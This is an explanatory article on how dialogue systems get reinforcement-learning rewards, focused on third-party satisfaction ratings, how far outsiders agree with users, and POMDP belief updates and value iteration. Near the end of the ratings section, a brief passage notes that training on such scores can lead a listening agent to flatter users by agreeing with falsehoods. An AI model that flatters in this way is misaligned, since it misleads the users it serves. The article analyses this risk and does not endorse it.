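# Learning rewards for dialogue systems from third-party satisfaction ratings

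## Why a dialogue system needs a reward, and where it can come from

A dialogue system is a program that converses with people in speech or text. Some book tickets or look up bus times, while others chat, keep a person company, or simply listen. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained dialogue systems by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher total reward.

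The reward for a booking system can depend on whether the user got the ticket. A friendly chat has no comparable outcome to check, so its reward has to come from somewhere else. Around 2010, researchers at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT used a third-party rater, a person who scores a conversation without having taken part in it. The rater read recorded conversations and judged how satisfying each would have been, and the researchers computed a reward from those judgements. This gives open conversation a training signal, but the system learns to satisfy someone who reads the conversation. How closely that reader's satisfaction matches the participant's is an open question.

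### The parts of a dialogue system

*Controlling Listening-oriented Dialogue using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues, 2010) describes the classical design as three modules that run in sequence. Utterance understanding turns the user's sentence into an abstract label, dialogue control uses that label to pick the kind of thing to say next, and utterance generation turns that choice into a sentence. The survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) divides dialogue control into a tracker, which keeps a record of the conversation so far, and a dialogue policy, the rule that chooses the next move from that record. Spoken systems also need a speech recogniser at the front. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) puts the word error rate at 15 to 30 per cent in places such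 as cars and public spaces, so the system often has to guess what the user said.

The modules exchange dialogue acts, which are labels that record what an utterance does and leave out most of its wording. In a film-booking system, Gao and colleagues write "How many tickets does the user need?" as request(num_tickets) and "The user wants to see the film in Seattle" as inform(city="seattle"). Different domains need different acts. For text chats in which one person listens to another, Meguro and colleagues drew up 32, including greeting, sympathy, paraphrase, filler and several kinds of question and self-disclosure.

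In one sample chat about food, the speaker mentions having had curry for dinner (self-disclosure of a fact) and asks whether the listener likes curry (a question about preference). The listener's "Yes, I do" counts as sympathy. A little later the listener asks, "Do you usually go out to eat?" (a question about habit). The speaker answers that every meal is home-cooked (self-disclosure of a habit), and the listener's "That sounds good!" counts as self-disclosure of a positive preference.

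Dialogue control sees only the string of labels. It may decide that a question about habit is due, and it is then up to the generation module to make the question about restaurants. The labels are also fairly rough. Two annotators labelled every sentence of the collected chats, and their agreement came to 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is not hard to see how they could differ: "Really?" carries the label "repeat" in the curry chat, while the list of definitions offers the same word as its example of "confirmation". (Translation from Japanese may account for some of that.)

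### State, action, policy, reward and return

A designer can write the dialogue policy by hand, as a flow chart or a list of rules. Young and colleagues describe flow-chart systems as expensive to build and often fragile in use, and Meguro and colleagues add that rules can hardly cover every situation in a conversation with few restrictions. Another option is to train the system to imitate recorded replies. This can work well, but Gao and colleagues note that imitation doesn't let the system explore policies that might be better than the recorded one. Reinforcement learning does, and explaining how it works requires a few terms.

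The state, s, is the situation in which the system has to act, for instance what the user has asked for and what the system has already said. The action, a, is what the system does next, usually a dialogue act. The policy, π, is the rule that goes from states to actions. The reward function, r(s, a), gives a number to each action in each state. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over the conversation, with later rewards usually counting for less:

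G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, a reward at the end of the dialogue counts as much as a reward now, and at γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Users respond differently to the same action, so the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return.

A restaurant enquiry makes a good worked example. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, gave each conversation 20 points if it succeeded and subtracted one point per turn. They illustrate the problem of scoring with a short dialogue in which the system speaks four times. Counting each system utterance as a turn and setting γ to 0.9, the sum for a success goes like this:

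| Turn | What the system does | Reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | greets the user and offers help | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | recommends an expensive English restaurant | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 | gives the phone number | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 4 | says goodbye, with the task complete | −1 + 20 = 19 | 0.729 | 13.851 |

The return is 11.141. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is 20 − 4 = 16, and a failed conversation of the same length gets −4.

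Working the same sum backwards gives a return of 19 from turn 4, −1 + 0.9 × 19 = 16.1 from turn 3, 13.49 from turn 2, and 11.141 again from turn 1. The greeting itself earned −1, but its return is high because of what followed it. This is why a policy trained on return can accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose the system could ask one more question to check that it had understood. Without discounting, the extra turn loses 1 point and success earns 20, so the question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Nobody has to write a rule about when to confirm, because the rule follows from the turn penalty and the success reward, and changing either can change the rule.

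Today's language-model assistants can be described in the same terms. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the reply, and the reward comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict how people or other models would judge a reply.

### Why booking is easy to score and listening is not

A bonus for success and a small penalty per turn make a sensible reward for booking because they describe what the user wants. Someone who phones for a cinema ticket wants the right ticket quickly. The dialogue state is also manageable. Sugiyama (2016), in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*, gives the example of a flight reservation, where a designer can list nearly everything that matters: departure, destination, schedule and budget.

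In open conversation, both parts of that reward fail. The penalty per turn fails because a long conversation can be a good sign. Gao and colleagues' overview of reinforcement learning for different kinds of dialogue treats the number of turns per session as something to minimise in task-oriented systems but maximise in social chatbots, where it is used to measure engagement. A long conversation suggests that something has gone wrong with a booking system, but that the user is enjoying talking to a companion. However, people also keep talking because they are confused or trying to clear up a misunderstanding, and turn counts cannot distinguish those cases from enjoyment.

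The success bonus is even harder to replace. Meguro and colleagues wanted a system that would satisfy a user's desire to speak and be heard. They said that nobody had yet applied their kind of reinforcement learning to this sort of conversation because such goals are vague. Sugiyama makes the same point about counselling agents, which have no obvious goal. A program cannot check a database to determine when a user has been heard.

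### Where the number can come from

The reward has to be available often, because training takes many conversations. Young and colleagues estimate that standard methods need around 100,000 conversations to train a real-world spoken system, so developers usually train against a simulated user, a program that imitates real users. Su's group used an algorithm that needs fewer conversations and trained on 500 with real people, but asking users to rate each one would still require a lot of questionnaires.

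Checking task success by program costs nothing per conversation, but it requires the user's goal. That goal is known in experiments, where researchers pay people to carry out set tasks, but normally not with ordinary callers. The check can also be too strict. In the four-turn restaurant dialogue, the user was instructed to get a phone number and an address, but forgot about the address and got only the phone number. The objective check recorded a failure and the user reported a success, so the same dialogue has an undiscounted return of −4 according to the check and 16 according to the user's report.

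The reward can come from the user's own judgment of whether the call succeeded. Su and colleagues tested this on a telephone system that gave information about some 150 restaurants and other venues in Cambridge. Paid callers answered one question at the end of each call: "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" One version of the system used the answer directly as the success signal. A second threw away every call on which the user and the objective check disagreed, and needed about 700 calls to collect 500 usable ones. A third learned a reward model as it went along, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. It asked for the caller's answer only when the prediction was uncertain, and it allowed for some answers being wrong.

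Between calls 400 and 500, callers reported success 90.7 per cent of the time with the face-value version, 91.7 per cent with the reward model and 85.0 per cent with the version that discarded disagreements. The gap between the top two is well within the noise. From call 500 to call 850, the gap was larger and statistically significant, with 87.1 per cent for the face-value version and 90.9 per cent for the reward model. The researchers attribute this to callers forgetting parts of their task and answering carelessly, which leads a policy trained directly on their answers to learn the errors.

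The reward model queried callers in only 454 of 2,550 training conversations. Among the conversations it scored without asking, callers rated 204 as failures, and the model recognised only 52 per cent of these, so close to a hundred failed calls still earned the success bonus. The experiment also measured success by the callers' own ratings, which the researchers considered unreliable. It therefore shows that a noise-tolerant model leads to more reported successes, but cannot show directly that more callers got what they needed.

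The user's score has further problems for a listening system. The question that Su's group asked does not apply to a chat, where the user was not looking for information. Scores from a broader question about satisfaction are hard to compare across users. Meguro and colleagues point out that two users who give identical scores may not be equally satisfied, since each applies a personal standard. Gao and colleagues also call feedback during or after a conversation intrusive and costly.

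Inverse reinforcement learning can find a reward function without asking anyone. It assumes that recorded human conversations were good ones and works out a reward function that would explain them. In the version Sugiyama sets out as background, a list of features f describes the situations that occur in a conversation, and the total reward is the weighted sum θ·f. Conversations with a higher total reward are more likely, with probability roughly proportional to exp(θ·f). The algorithm adjusts the weights θ to make the recorded conversations as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the resulting reward function.

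The method's weak point is its assumption that the recordings are good. Sugiyama objects that it treats them all as equally good, although ordinary chats include plenty of dull or clumsy stretches. Discarding the mediocre recordings makes the estimate worse, because the data are already thin relative to the many possible combinations of situation and reply. Several research groups have instead recorded experts in Wizard of Oz experiments, where a hidden person performs part of the machine's work. Su and colleagues consider this costly and see no reason to suppose that the hidden person acts optimally, especially when the speech recogniser makes many errors. A later variant, which Gao and colleagues credit to Liu and Lane, trains a network to tell human dialogues from the system's own and rewards the system for passing as human. This variant still assumes that human dialogue is good, since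 it counts anything a human would say as good.

Scores from a third-party rater address several of these difficulties. The rater can work from recordings, so users don't have to answer a questionnaire, and the conversations don't need a task or goal. Because the scores separate better conversations from worse ones, the mediocre recordings become useful evidence of what to avoid. Meguro and colleagues had one woman, who had been neither speaker nor listener, rate each conversation on a seven-point scale for how much she would have felt heard if she had been the speaker. They preferred her to the original speakers for consistency, because one rater's scores at least come from the same standard.

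Third-party ratings also have drawbacks. Su and colleagues note that expert ratings are hard to obtain in practice. Sugiyama objects that third-party ratings only rank conversations. A 6 is better than a 3 but not necessarily twice as good, yet reinforcement learning adds rewards together as though they were quantities. The rater also has to imagine how the speaker felt. Meguro and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They aimed for a policy that maximised the average reward for the rater, and thought they should verify it before trying to adapt it to two or more people.

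## What an outsider's satisfaction rating measures

Meguro and colleagues asked their rater to score how far she would have felt heard if she had been the speaker, so her scores describe an experience she imagined. Suppose the listener asks a string of questions about cooking. If the rater would have enjoyed them, a high score is correct even if the real speaker found them nosy.

Small changes in the instructions change what a rating measures. In *Modeling User Satisfaction Transitions in Dialogues from Overall Ratings* (2010), another NTT study from the same year, Higashinaka, Minami and colleagues had an outsider score both individual utterances and whole conversations. After each utterance by the system or the listener, she scored how she would have felt on receiving it. She could not read ahead, since a real participant doesn't know what comes next, and every conversation started at 4,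 the neutral point. She scored a whole conversation only after reading it to the end.

The rater also scored several qualities separately. In one chat, the user explained that rabbits were small and warm, and the system replied, "You like them because they are warm." She gave this 7 for smoothness and 7 for willingness to continue, but only 5 for closeness. For listening chats, she also scored how good a listener the person was, which is closer to grading a performance than to imagining how someone felt.

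### Satisfaction, quality and success

Researchers use "user satisfaction" loosely, and several different measures sit close to the NTT rating:

| Measure | Who supplies it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined satisfaction (the NTT rating) | an outsider | How would I have felt in the user's place? |
| Estimated satisfaction | an outsider | How did this user feel? |
| User rating | the user | How do I feel about this conversation? |
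| Interaction Quality | trained outsiders with written guidelines | How satisfactory has the conversation been up to this exchange? |
| Task success | a program or person who knows the user's goal | Did the user get what they came for? |

Estimating a speaker's satisfaction is easy to confuse with imagining oneself in the speaker's place. Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023), in *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, used Hazumi, a collection of recorded chats between members of the public and an on-screen character that a hidden person controlled. Outsiders watched the videos and scored how much the participant was enjoying the chat. That question has a right answer, at least in principle, and the participant is best placed to know it. The NTT question is about the rater, and it doesn't specify whether she should keep her own tastes when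 she imagines being the speaker or adopt the speaker's. If she could adopt the speaker's tastes completely, the two questions would be equivalent.

Researchers at Ulm University developed Interaction Quality on recordings of a telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh. Raters listen to a call and score every exchange, meaning a system utterance and the user's reply. *Towards Quality-Adaptive Spoken Dialogue Management* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2012) lists the five labels as "satisfied" (5), "slightly unsatisfied", "unsatisfied", "very unsatisfied" and "extremely unsatisfied" (1). It describes a published set of 200 calls in which three raters labelled 4,885 exchanges. The raters take the user's point of view, but written guidelines constrain their scoring.

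Four of the five labels are degrees of dissatisfaction, so the scale measures how much has gone wrong and has no label for delight. Every call starts at 5, on the reasoning that nothing unsatisfying has happened yet. This makes sense for a bus information line but suits a friendly chat less well, because a chat can start out indifferent and become enjoyable. The NTT study allows for that by starting ratings at neutral.

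Higashinaka's group at NTT had a precedent for using outsiders, a 2008 paper by Keelan Evanini and colleagues that they say likewise used a third person's rating "for the sake of consistency". *System and Method for Robust Evaluation of the User Experience*, a patent application by Dayanidhi, Evanini and colleagues (2010), describes a score called Caller Experience. Listeners who know how a telephone system works judge how well it treated the caller, compared with the best imaginable conversation with a human about the same subject, given the same information. The inventors distinguish this from the caller's emotional state, which may have causes outside the call. NTT therefore kept the outside rater but changed the question from how well the system treated the caller to how the conversation would have felt.

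Amazon's Response Quality rating is closer to a measure of task success. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas had outsiders score each reply from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. A reply gets 1 if Alexa fails to understand and fulfil the request, 3 if it partly satisfies the request or explains how to get it done, and 5 if it satisfies the request completely and efficiently. Unlike Interaction Quality raters, these raters did not have to keep a running judgement of the conversation.

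Even in task-oriented systems, a successful conversation can be a poor one, as when a caller gets the right bus time after six misunderstandings. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, experts rate the quality of the whole conversation and separately label whether the user reached the goal and what sentiment the user showed. The study found that such labels do not fully account for the quality rating.

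### The argument for an outsider

The argument for using an outsider's ratings has three premises: different users mean different things by the same score, a single rater applies one standard throughout, and consistent scores are easier to learn. If all three hold, an outsider's scores look like better training data than the users' own.

There is good evidence that users judge the same dialogue differently. In *A Closer Look at Quality Judgments of Spoken Dialog Systems*, Engelbrecht, Hartard and colleagues (2009) had 25 people make the same five scripted calls to a restaurant line. A hidden operator played the prompts, and the misunderstandings came at fixed points. After each turn, the callers rated the call so far on a five-point scale from "bad" to "excellent". In the call plotted for all 25 callers, ratings of the first turn already ranged from 3 to 5, although everyone had heard much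 the same thing. Most callers lowered their rating after an error, but some raised it, and explained in interviews afterwards that they liked how the system had offered help and rephrased its question.

The spread on the first turn may only reflect how people use the rating scale, in which case removing it loses nothing. But the callers who raised their ratings seem to have been more satisfied by an event that annoyed other people. Replacing the callers' ratings with one outsider's removes both kinds of difference, and the second matters for a system meant to satisfy users. Engelbrecht's group draw nearly the opposite conclusion from NTT's, arguing that a model should predict the spread of judgements across potential users rather than one correct value.

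Researchers can also correct for generous and harsh scorers without bringing in an outsider. Engelbrecht and colleagues rescaled each caller's ratings to the same average and spread. Task success then explained 24.1 per cent of the variation in ratings, up from 14.8 per cent, while the gain for the other dialogue features was below 2.5 percentage points. The 37 speakers in the NTT chats averaged 34 conversations each, which would have been plenty for this kind of correction. But this correction can't distinguish a speaker who really was happier in every conversation from one who merely scores generously, so it removes both differences.

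A single rater may not apply the same standard throughout, because a person's standard can drift over 1,260 conversations. The usual check is to have the rater score some conversations twice, but Meguro and colleagues do not report doing this. The Caller Experience method uses several raters instead. Dayanidhi and colleagues average scores that differ by one point. If the gap is larger, the raters go back to the call, sometimes after discussing it, until their scores are within a point of each other. The resulting score is stable, but agreement reached this way is not evidence that the raters independently heard the same thing.

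A rater can be consistent and still have unusual preferences. If the only rater likes being asked questions, her scores will imply that questions make people feel heard, and a system trained on those scores will ask a lot of questions. Guidelines and panels of raters reduce the influence of one person's taste, although guidelines also reflect the tastes of the people who write them.

Ultes and colleagues (2012) add that outsiders are less biased than users because they are not swayed by factors such as the sound of the synthetic voice. This is useful for tuning a dialogue policy, which cannot change the voice. But users who dislike the voice are less satisfied, so a score that leaves this out no longer measures their satisfaction.

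Evidence suggests that outsiders' ratings are easier to learn to predict than users' own, perhaps because they are more consistent. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) trained five kinds of classifier on automatically logged features of bus calls, once to predict the callers' scores and once to predict those of "experts", who were advanced students of computer science and engineering. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.48 to 0.61 for callers and 0.69 to 0.79 for experts. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern.

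But a target can be easy to learn and still be the wrong target. If a rater scored every conversation by its length, her scores would be consistent and easy to predict, but they wouldn't measure whether anyone felt heard. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the outsider's standard tracks what users feel.

When Ultes and colleagues tested the expert-trained classifiers against callers' scores, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.60, about the same as for classifiers trained on callers' scores. Their accuracy in predicting the exact score, averaged over the five levels, was only 34 to 35 per cent, compared with 36 to 50 per cent for classifiers trained on callers' scores and 20 per cent for guessing. The expert scores therefore preserved much of the ordering of better and worse moments, but were less useful for predicting a caller's exact score. The researchers suspect that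 the uneven distribution of ratings made the correlations look similar, so even the result on ordering needs some caution.

### How far outsiders agree with each other and with users

Whether outsiders follow users' feelings is something researchers can measure. The main results vary widely:

| Study | What people scored | Correlation between outsiders | Correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|
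| Sugiyama | whole listening chats | 0.211 | – |
| Ultes and colleagues | exchanges in bus calls (Interaction Quality) | – | 0.66 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Alexa turns (Response Quality) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues | Alexa turns (Interaction Quality) | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Komatani and colleagues | exchanges in chats (enjoyment) | – | 0.43 |
| Komatani and colleagues | whole chats (rapport) | – | 0.34 |

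Sugiyama's figure matters most for the listening agents, because it comes from the same collection of NTT chats. Two outsiders each scored 1,259 chats for how heard they would have felt. Their scores ranked pairs of chats in the same order 63.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Sugiyama also selected the 711 chats on which the two scores differed by no more than one point. On the remaining 44 per cent, the scores were at least two points apart on a seven-point scale. Within the selected chats, the raters ordered pairs the same way 92.5 per cent of the time, largely because those chats had been selected for agreement.

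The two raters agreed more at the extremes. The 15 chats that one rater scored highest averaged 4.90 from the other, and the 15 scored lowest averaged 2.86. Two strangers can apparently tell a very good listening chat from a very poor one, but they disagree about many of the chats in between.

A standard formula from psychological testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows how much it would help to add raters. If r is the correlation between two single raters, and they differ only through independent errors, the average of k raters has a reliability of

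R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average rating from k raters and the average from another k. With r = 0.211, reliability is 0.35 for two raters, 0.57 for five, and 0.80 for about 15. This calculation treats every disagreement as error. If the raters disagree because they want different things from a listener, averaging produces a stable score for a typical reader that may be a poor one for any particular speaker.

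Agreement between experts and users looks much better for the bus calls. In a laboratory study, 38 users made 128 calls, with 2,897 exchanges in total, and scored them as they went along. The experts' scores correlated with the users' at 0.66. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.5, and the two sets of scores still differed significantly. Ultes and colleagues conclude that researchers should generally use expert ratings, because they are similar enough to users' ratings and much cheaper.

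For a telephone service this is a reasonable trade, because anyone can hear much of what annoys a caller, such as a repeated question or a misheard street name. The 0.66 probably overstates the agreement a little, because both groups' scores start at 5 in every call by design. Successive exchanges in the same call are also far from independent, so the 2,897 exchanges provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

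Amazon's figure of 0.76 comes from a small study in which eight users pursued 30 set goals. For half the goals, the users scored each reply on its own, and three outsiders scored 950 turns for Response Quality. For the other half, the users scored the conversation so far, and three other outsiders scored 700 turns for Interaction Quality. The Interaction Quality raters hardly agreed with each other (0.20) or with the users (0.32).

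Bodigutla and colleagues attribute this to conversations that move between domains, for example from music to the calendar to the weather. Raters who keep a running score have to decide when the user has started on something new, and their kappa for that decision was only 0.16. This is plausible, but the users answered different questions about different goals, so the gap between 0.76 and 0.32 doesn't come entirely from the rating scheme. The 0.76 also doesn't transfer easily to listening, because an outsider can see whether Alexa cancelled an appointment much more clearly than whether somebody felt heard.

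Hazumi is a better guide to open conversation. Immediately after a chat, 60 participants watched the video of themselves and scored their enjoyment of each exchange from 1 to 7. Five outsiders watched the same videos and scored the participants' enjoyment on the same scale. The correlation between a participant's scores and the outsiders' mean scores averaged 0.43, but it ranged from 0.01 for one participant to 0.79 for another, so outsiders followed some people's enjoyment much more closely than others'.

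After the chat, participants also filled in an 18-item questionnaire about rapport, or how well the two sides had got on. Outsiders answered the same items about the participants. Across 155 participants, the correlation between the participants' average scores and the outsiders' was 0.34. It was 0.38 for "unsatisfying" and 0.32 for "boring", but only 0.13 for "friendly" and 0.07 for "cooperative".

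These results are the clearest example of ratings that are consistent but not accurate. The five outsiders' average rapport score was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.81 and 0.88. Alpha estimates the same kind of reliability as R above. Noise among the outsiders therefore cannot explain most of the gap between their ratings and the participants'. Adding more outsiders would make their average steadier but not much closer to what participants reported.

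Komatani and colleagues think that outsiders go by a simple impression of whether the chat went well or badly. A single underlying dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the outsiders' answers to the 18 items, against 48 per cent for the participants'. Part of that difference may come from averaging the answers of five outsiders, which smooths out individual quirks, whereas each participant answered alone. Still, the difference fits with the weak correlations on the more specific items.

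*Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024) trained a language model on the text of the same 60 chats to predict scores, then compared its predictions with the participants' own scores. When the model was trained on the outsiders' average scores, the correlation was only about 0.14. Training on the participants' scores raised it only slightly, but also giving the model a marker for which participant was speaking raised it to 0.496.

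The paper concludes that outsiders' scores are useless for predicting participants' scores, which seems too strong. The outsiders themselves reached 0.43 within each participant's chat, though they could see faces and hear voices and the model could not. The jump from adding the marker may have occurred because the training and test material came from the same 60 people, so a model given the speaker's identity can learn that one person usually gives 6 and another usually gives 4. If so, the result supports both NTT's premise that people use the scale differently and the objection that an outsider's score misses what is particular to the user.

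The studies suggest that outsiders' ratings match users' ratings best when the user has made a request and everyone can tell whether the system met it. They match less well in open chat, where a designer has no task success to measure instead. This comparison is rough because the studies used different scales and questions. Neither Meguro's group nor Sugiyama reports how outsiders' scores compared with the speakers' in the NTT listening chats.

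### A bored user and a wrong answer

A speaker who is tired of talking about pets may be too polite to show it and keep typing "Ha-ha" and "Absolutely!" The NTT chats were text only, so a rater could not see a yawn or hear a flat voice. An outsider who tries to estimate this speaker's enjoyment will probably score the chat too high. NTT's question lets the rater ignore the speaker's politeness and give a low score because she would have been bored herself. But this works only to the extent that she and the speaker find the same things boring.

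Hazumi offers some evidence on politeness, but it can be interpreted in two ways. The five outsiders disagreed less about participants who described themselves as agreeable, a personality trait that covers warmth and cooperation (the correlation between agreeableness and disagreement was −0.26). Komatani and colleagues suggest that agreeable people try to express their feelings in a way that others can recognise. It is equally possible that agreeable people look pleased whether or not they are, and that the outsiders all agree about how they look.

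Another result is a reason to take the second reading seriously. Outsiders reported more rapport for participants who seemed more agreeable to them (a correlation of 0.68), but their ratings of agreeableness had almost no relation to the participants' own (0.06). A direct test would be to check whether outsiders' enjoyment scores are more accurate for agreeable participants. The 30 people recorded in one part of the collection supplied data on both enjoyment and agreeableness, but the paper does not report that comparison.

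The user's own rating may not be a reliable measure of satisfaction either, since someone who is polite in conversation may also be polite on a questionnaire. But Komatani's group mention earlier work in which physiological signals improved predictions of participants' reported enjoyment, which suggests that people's reports contain something observers cannot see.

Suppose a caller asks for the last bus home, gets the wrong time, says thank you and hangs up happy. Task success is zero, but the user rating is high if the caller gives it before discovering the mistake. An outsider's rating depends on the question she is asked and on what she knows. Under NTT's wording, she should give a high score even if she notices the mistake, because in the caller's place she would not have known. Under the Caller Experience standard, she should give a low score, because a competent human with the same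 timetable would have done better.

The reply should also score low on Amazon's scale, because it did not satisfy the request. However, Bodigutla and colleagues told their raters to use the user's next reaction, such as frustration or a rephrased request, as evidence. This is sensible for most turns, but a user who believes a wrong answer has no reason to be frustrated or to rephrase. A rater who doesn't check the timetable is likely to make the same mistake as the caller. In the Cambridge restaurant calls, some callers forgot part of their task and reported success anyway, and an outsider would have needed the task instructions to notice.

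Listening agents answer few factual questions, but they face a version of the same problem. A speaker may feel heard when a listener agrees with something false, and an outsider imagining being the speaker may feel the same. Training on such scores can favour flattery. When a wrong answer pleases the user, separate labels for goal completion and sentiment record both facts. But reinforcement learning requires a single reward value, so the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each label.

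## Choosing what to say when the user's state is hidden

A reward function scores an action in a given state, but a dialogue system can rarely determine the current state with certainty. Asking about the user's holiday might warrant a high reward if the user would like a prompt, but a low one if the user was about to start a story anyway. Users seldom say which is the case, so the system usually has to choose without this information.

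Spoken dialogue systems mishear words, and *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) points out that they cannot reliably detect these errors. Typed chat avoids mishearing, but people still leave their goals and moods unstated, and both can change between turns.

The usual mathematical model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Affective Dialogue Management Using Factored POMDPs* (Bui, Zwiers and colleagues, 2010) explains it with the image, taken from earlier work, of a frog jumping between lily pads. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the frog can see which pad it is on. In a POMDP, mist covers the pond, and the frog has to infer its position from whatever it can see.

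### The parts of a POMDP

| Part | Symbol | Example from a listening chat |
|---|---|---|
| States | s | the user wants to talk, or wants to be asked something |
| Actions | a | the system asks a question or expresses sympathy |
| Observations | o | the dialogue act that the system detects in the user's reply |
| Transition probabilities | T(s, a, s′) | the chance that the user moves from state s to state s′ after action a |
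| Observation probabilities | Z(s′, a, o) | the chance of detecting o if the user is now in state s′ |
| Reward | r(s, a) | how good it is to take action a when the user is in state s |
| Discount factor | γ | how much later rewards count |
| Initial belief | b₀ | the probability of each state before anyone speaks |

The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the conversation got there. Taken literally, this is false of most conversations, because a third question in a row feels different from the first. Designers therefore include the relevant history in the state, for instance by recording how many questions the system has just asked.

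An MDP has no observations or observation probabilities, so a dialogue system built on one treats its best guess about the state as the truth. Young and colleagues report that researchers lost interest in MDPs for dialogue as it became clear that ignoring uncertainty was limiting performance.

### Updating the belief

The belief state, b, gives a probability to each hidden state. After the system takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

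b′(s′) = η · Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum over every state the user might have been in gives a predicted probability for each state the user might be in now. Z weights each prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and η scales the new probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the system's belief is 0.6 that the user wants to talk and 0.4 that the user wants to be asked, and it asks a question. A user who wanted to talk still wants to with probability 0.7, and a user who wanted to be asked now wants to talk with probability 0.8. The user then replies with a self-disclosure, which has probability 0.5 if the user wants to talk and 0.2 if the user wants to be asked.

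| Step | Wants to talk | Wants to be asked |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the question | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prediction after the question | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.74 | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26 |
| Multiplied by the chance of self-disclosure | 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.37 | 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.422 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Asking the question raises the belief in "wants to talk" from 0.6 to 0.74 before the user has replied, which is about half of the total rise to 0.88. If the user had answered with anything other than a self-disclosure, the belief would then have fallen to 0.64, still above where it started.

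A second question and a second self-disclosure would lower the belief slightly, to 0.86. Evidence doesn't accumulate here because the user may change state every turn, but it does when the hidden state stays the same, as a caller's choice of restaurant usually does. Suppose a caller says "Thai" twice over a bad line. The recogniser first gives 0.5 to Turkish, 0.4 to Thai and 0.1 to Tibetan, then 0.5 to Tibetan, 0.4 to Thai and 0.1 to Turkish. If the three were equally likely at the start and the scores serve as observation probabilities, multiplying them gives 0.16 for Thai and 0.05 for each of the others, so the final belief in Thai is 0.62, even though Thai never had the top score. A system that kept only its best guess would have gone from Turkish to Tibetan.

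These calculations need realistic probabilities, which designers often write by hand. In their teaching example, Bui and colleagues base them on common sense and published work on emotion recognition. Young and colleagues argue that designers often have good reason for some hand-written values, such as the assumption that a user's goal stays constant. Algorithms can estimate the probabilities from recorded conversations without anyone labelling the hidden states, but an early attempt used a system with only seven states and did not scale well.

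K. J. Åström showed in 1965 that the belief summarises the whole history of actions and observations. A system with a correct model of the user can therefore choose what to say from the belief alone and do as well as it would with the full transcript.

### The value of a belief

The value of a belief, V(b), is the return the system can expect from that point on if it makes the best choice at every turn. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

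V(b) = maxₐ [ r(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

Here r(b, a) is the reward for action a averaged over the hidden states, and b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. For each action, the system adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the beliefs that might follow, then picks the action with the highest total.

Bui and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tutoring program whose student feels either good or bad. The program can comfort the student, offer encouragement, or check, which means consulting an emotion recogniser that is right 90 per cent of the time. The designers chose these rewards:

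| Action | Student feels good | Student feels bad |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | −10 | 10 |
| Check | −1 | −1 |
| Encourage | 5 | −10 |

Suppose the two feelings are equally likely and only one turn remains. Comforting is then the best choice, with an average reward of 0, compared with −1 for checking and −2.5 for encouraging. Checking is best only when the probability that the student feels bad is between 0.40 and 0.45, because comforting and encouraging both have average rewards below −1 in that range.

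With two turns left, a check becomes useful because there is still a turn in which to act on the result. In Bui's model, the student's feeling persists through a check with probability 0.9. Starting from even odds, the check moves the probability of feeling bad to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. At 0.9, comforting on the last turn is worth 8, and at 0.1, encouraging is worth 3.5, for an average of 5.75. With γ at 0.9, checking first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5.75 = 4.175, while comforting straight away is worth −0.9 and encouraging straight away is worth −2.5. Checking is now the best choice over a wider range, whenever the probability of feeling bad is between about 0.21 and 0.70.

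Value iteration extends this calculation backwards, from one turn remaining to two, then three, and so on, until another turn makes almost no difference. Bui and colleagues' rule is to stop once no belief's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ)/2γ in a round, which guarantees a policy within ε of the best possible. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the largest change must fall below about 0.006.

V(b) is difficult to compute directly because there are infinitely many beliefs between 0 and 1, but the value of any fixed plan is a straight line in b. The plan "check, then comfort or encourage depending on the result" is worth 2.555 if the student starts out feeling good and 5.795 if the student starts out feeling bad. For beliefs in between, its value is the weighted average of the two. V(b) is the height of the highest line at b. With more than two states, the lines become flat surfaces, known as alpha-vectors.

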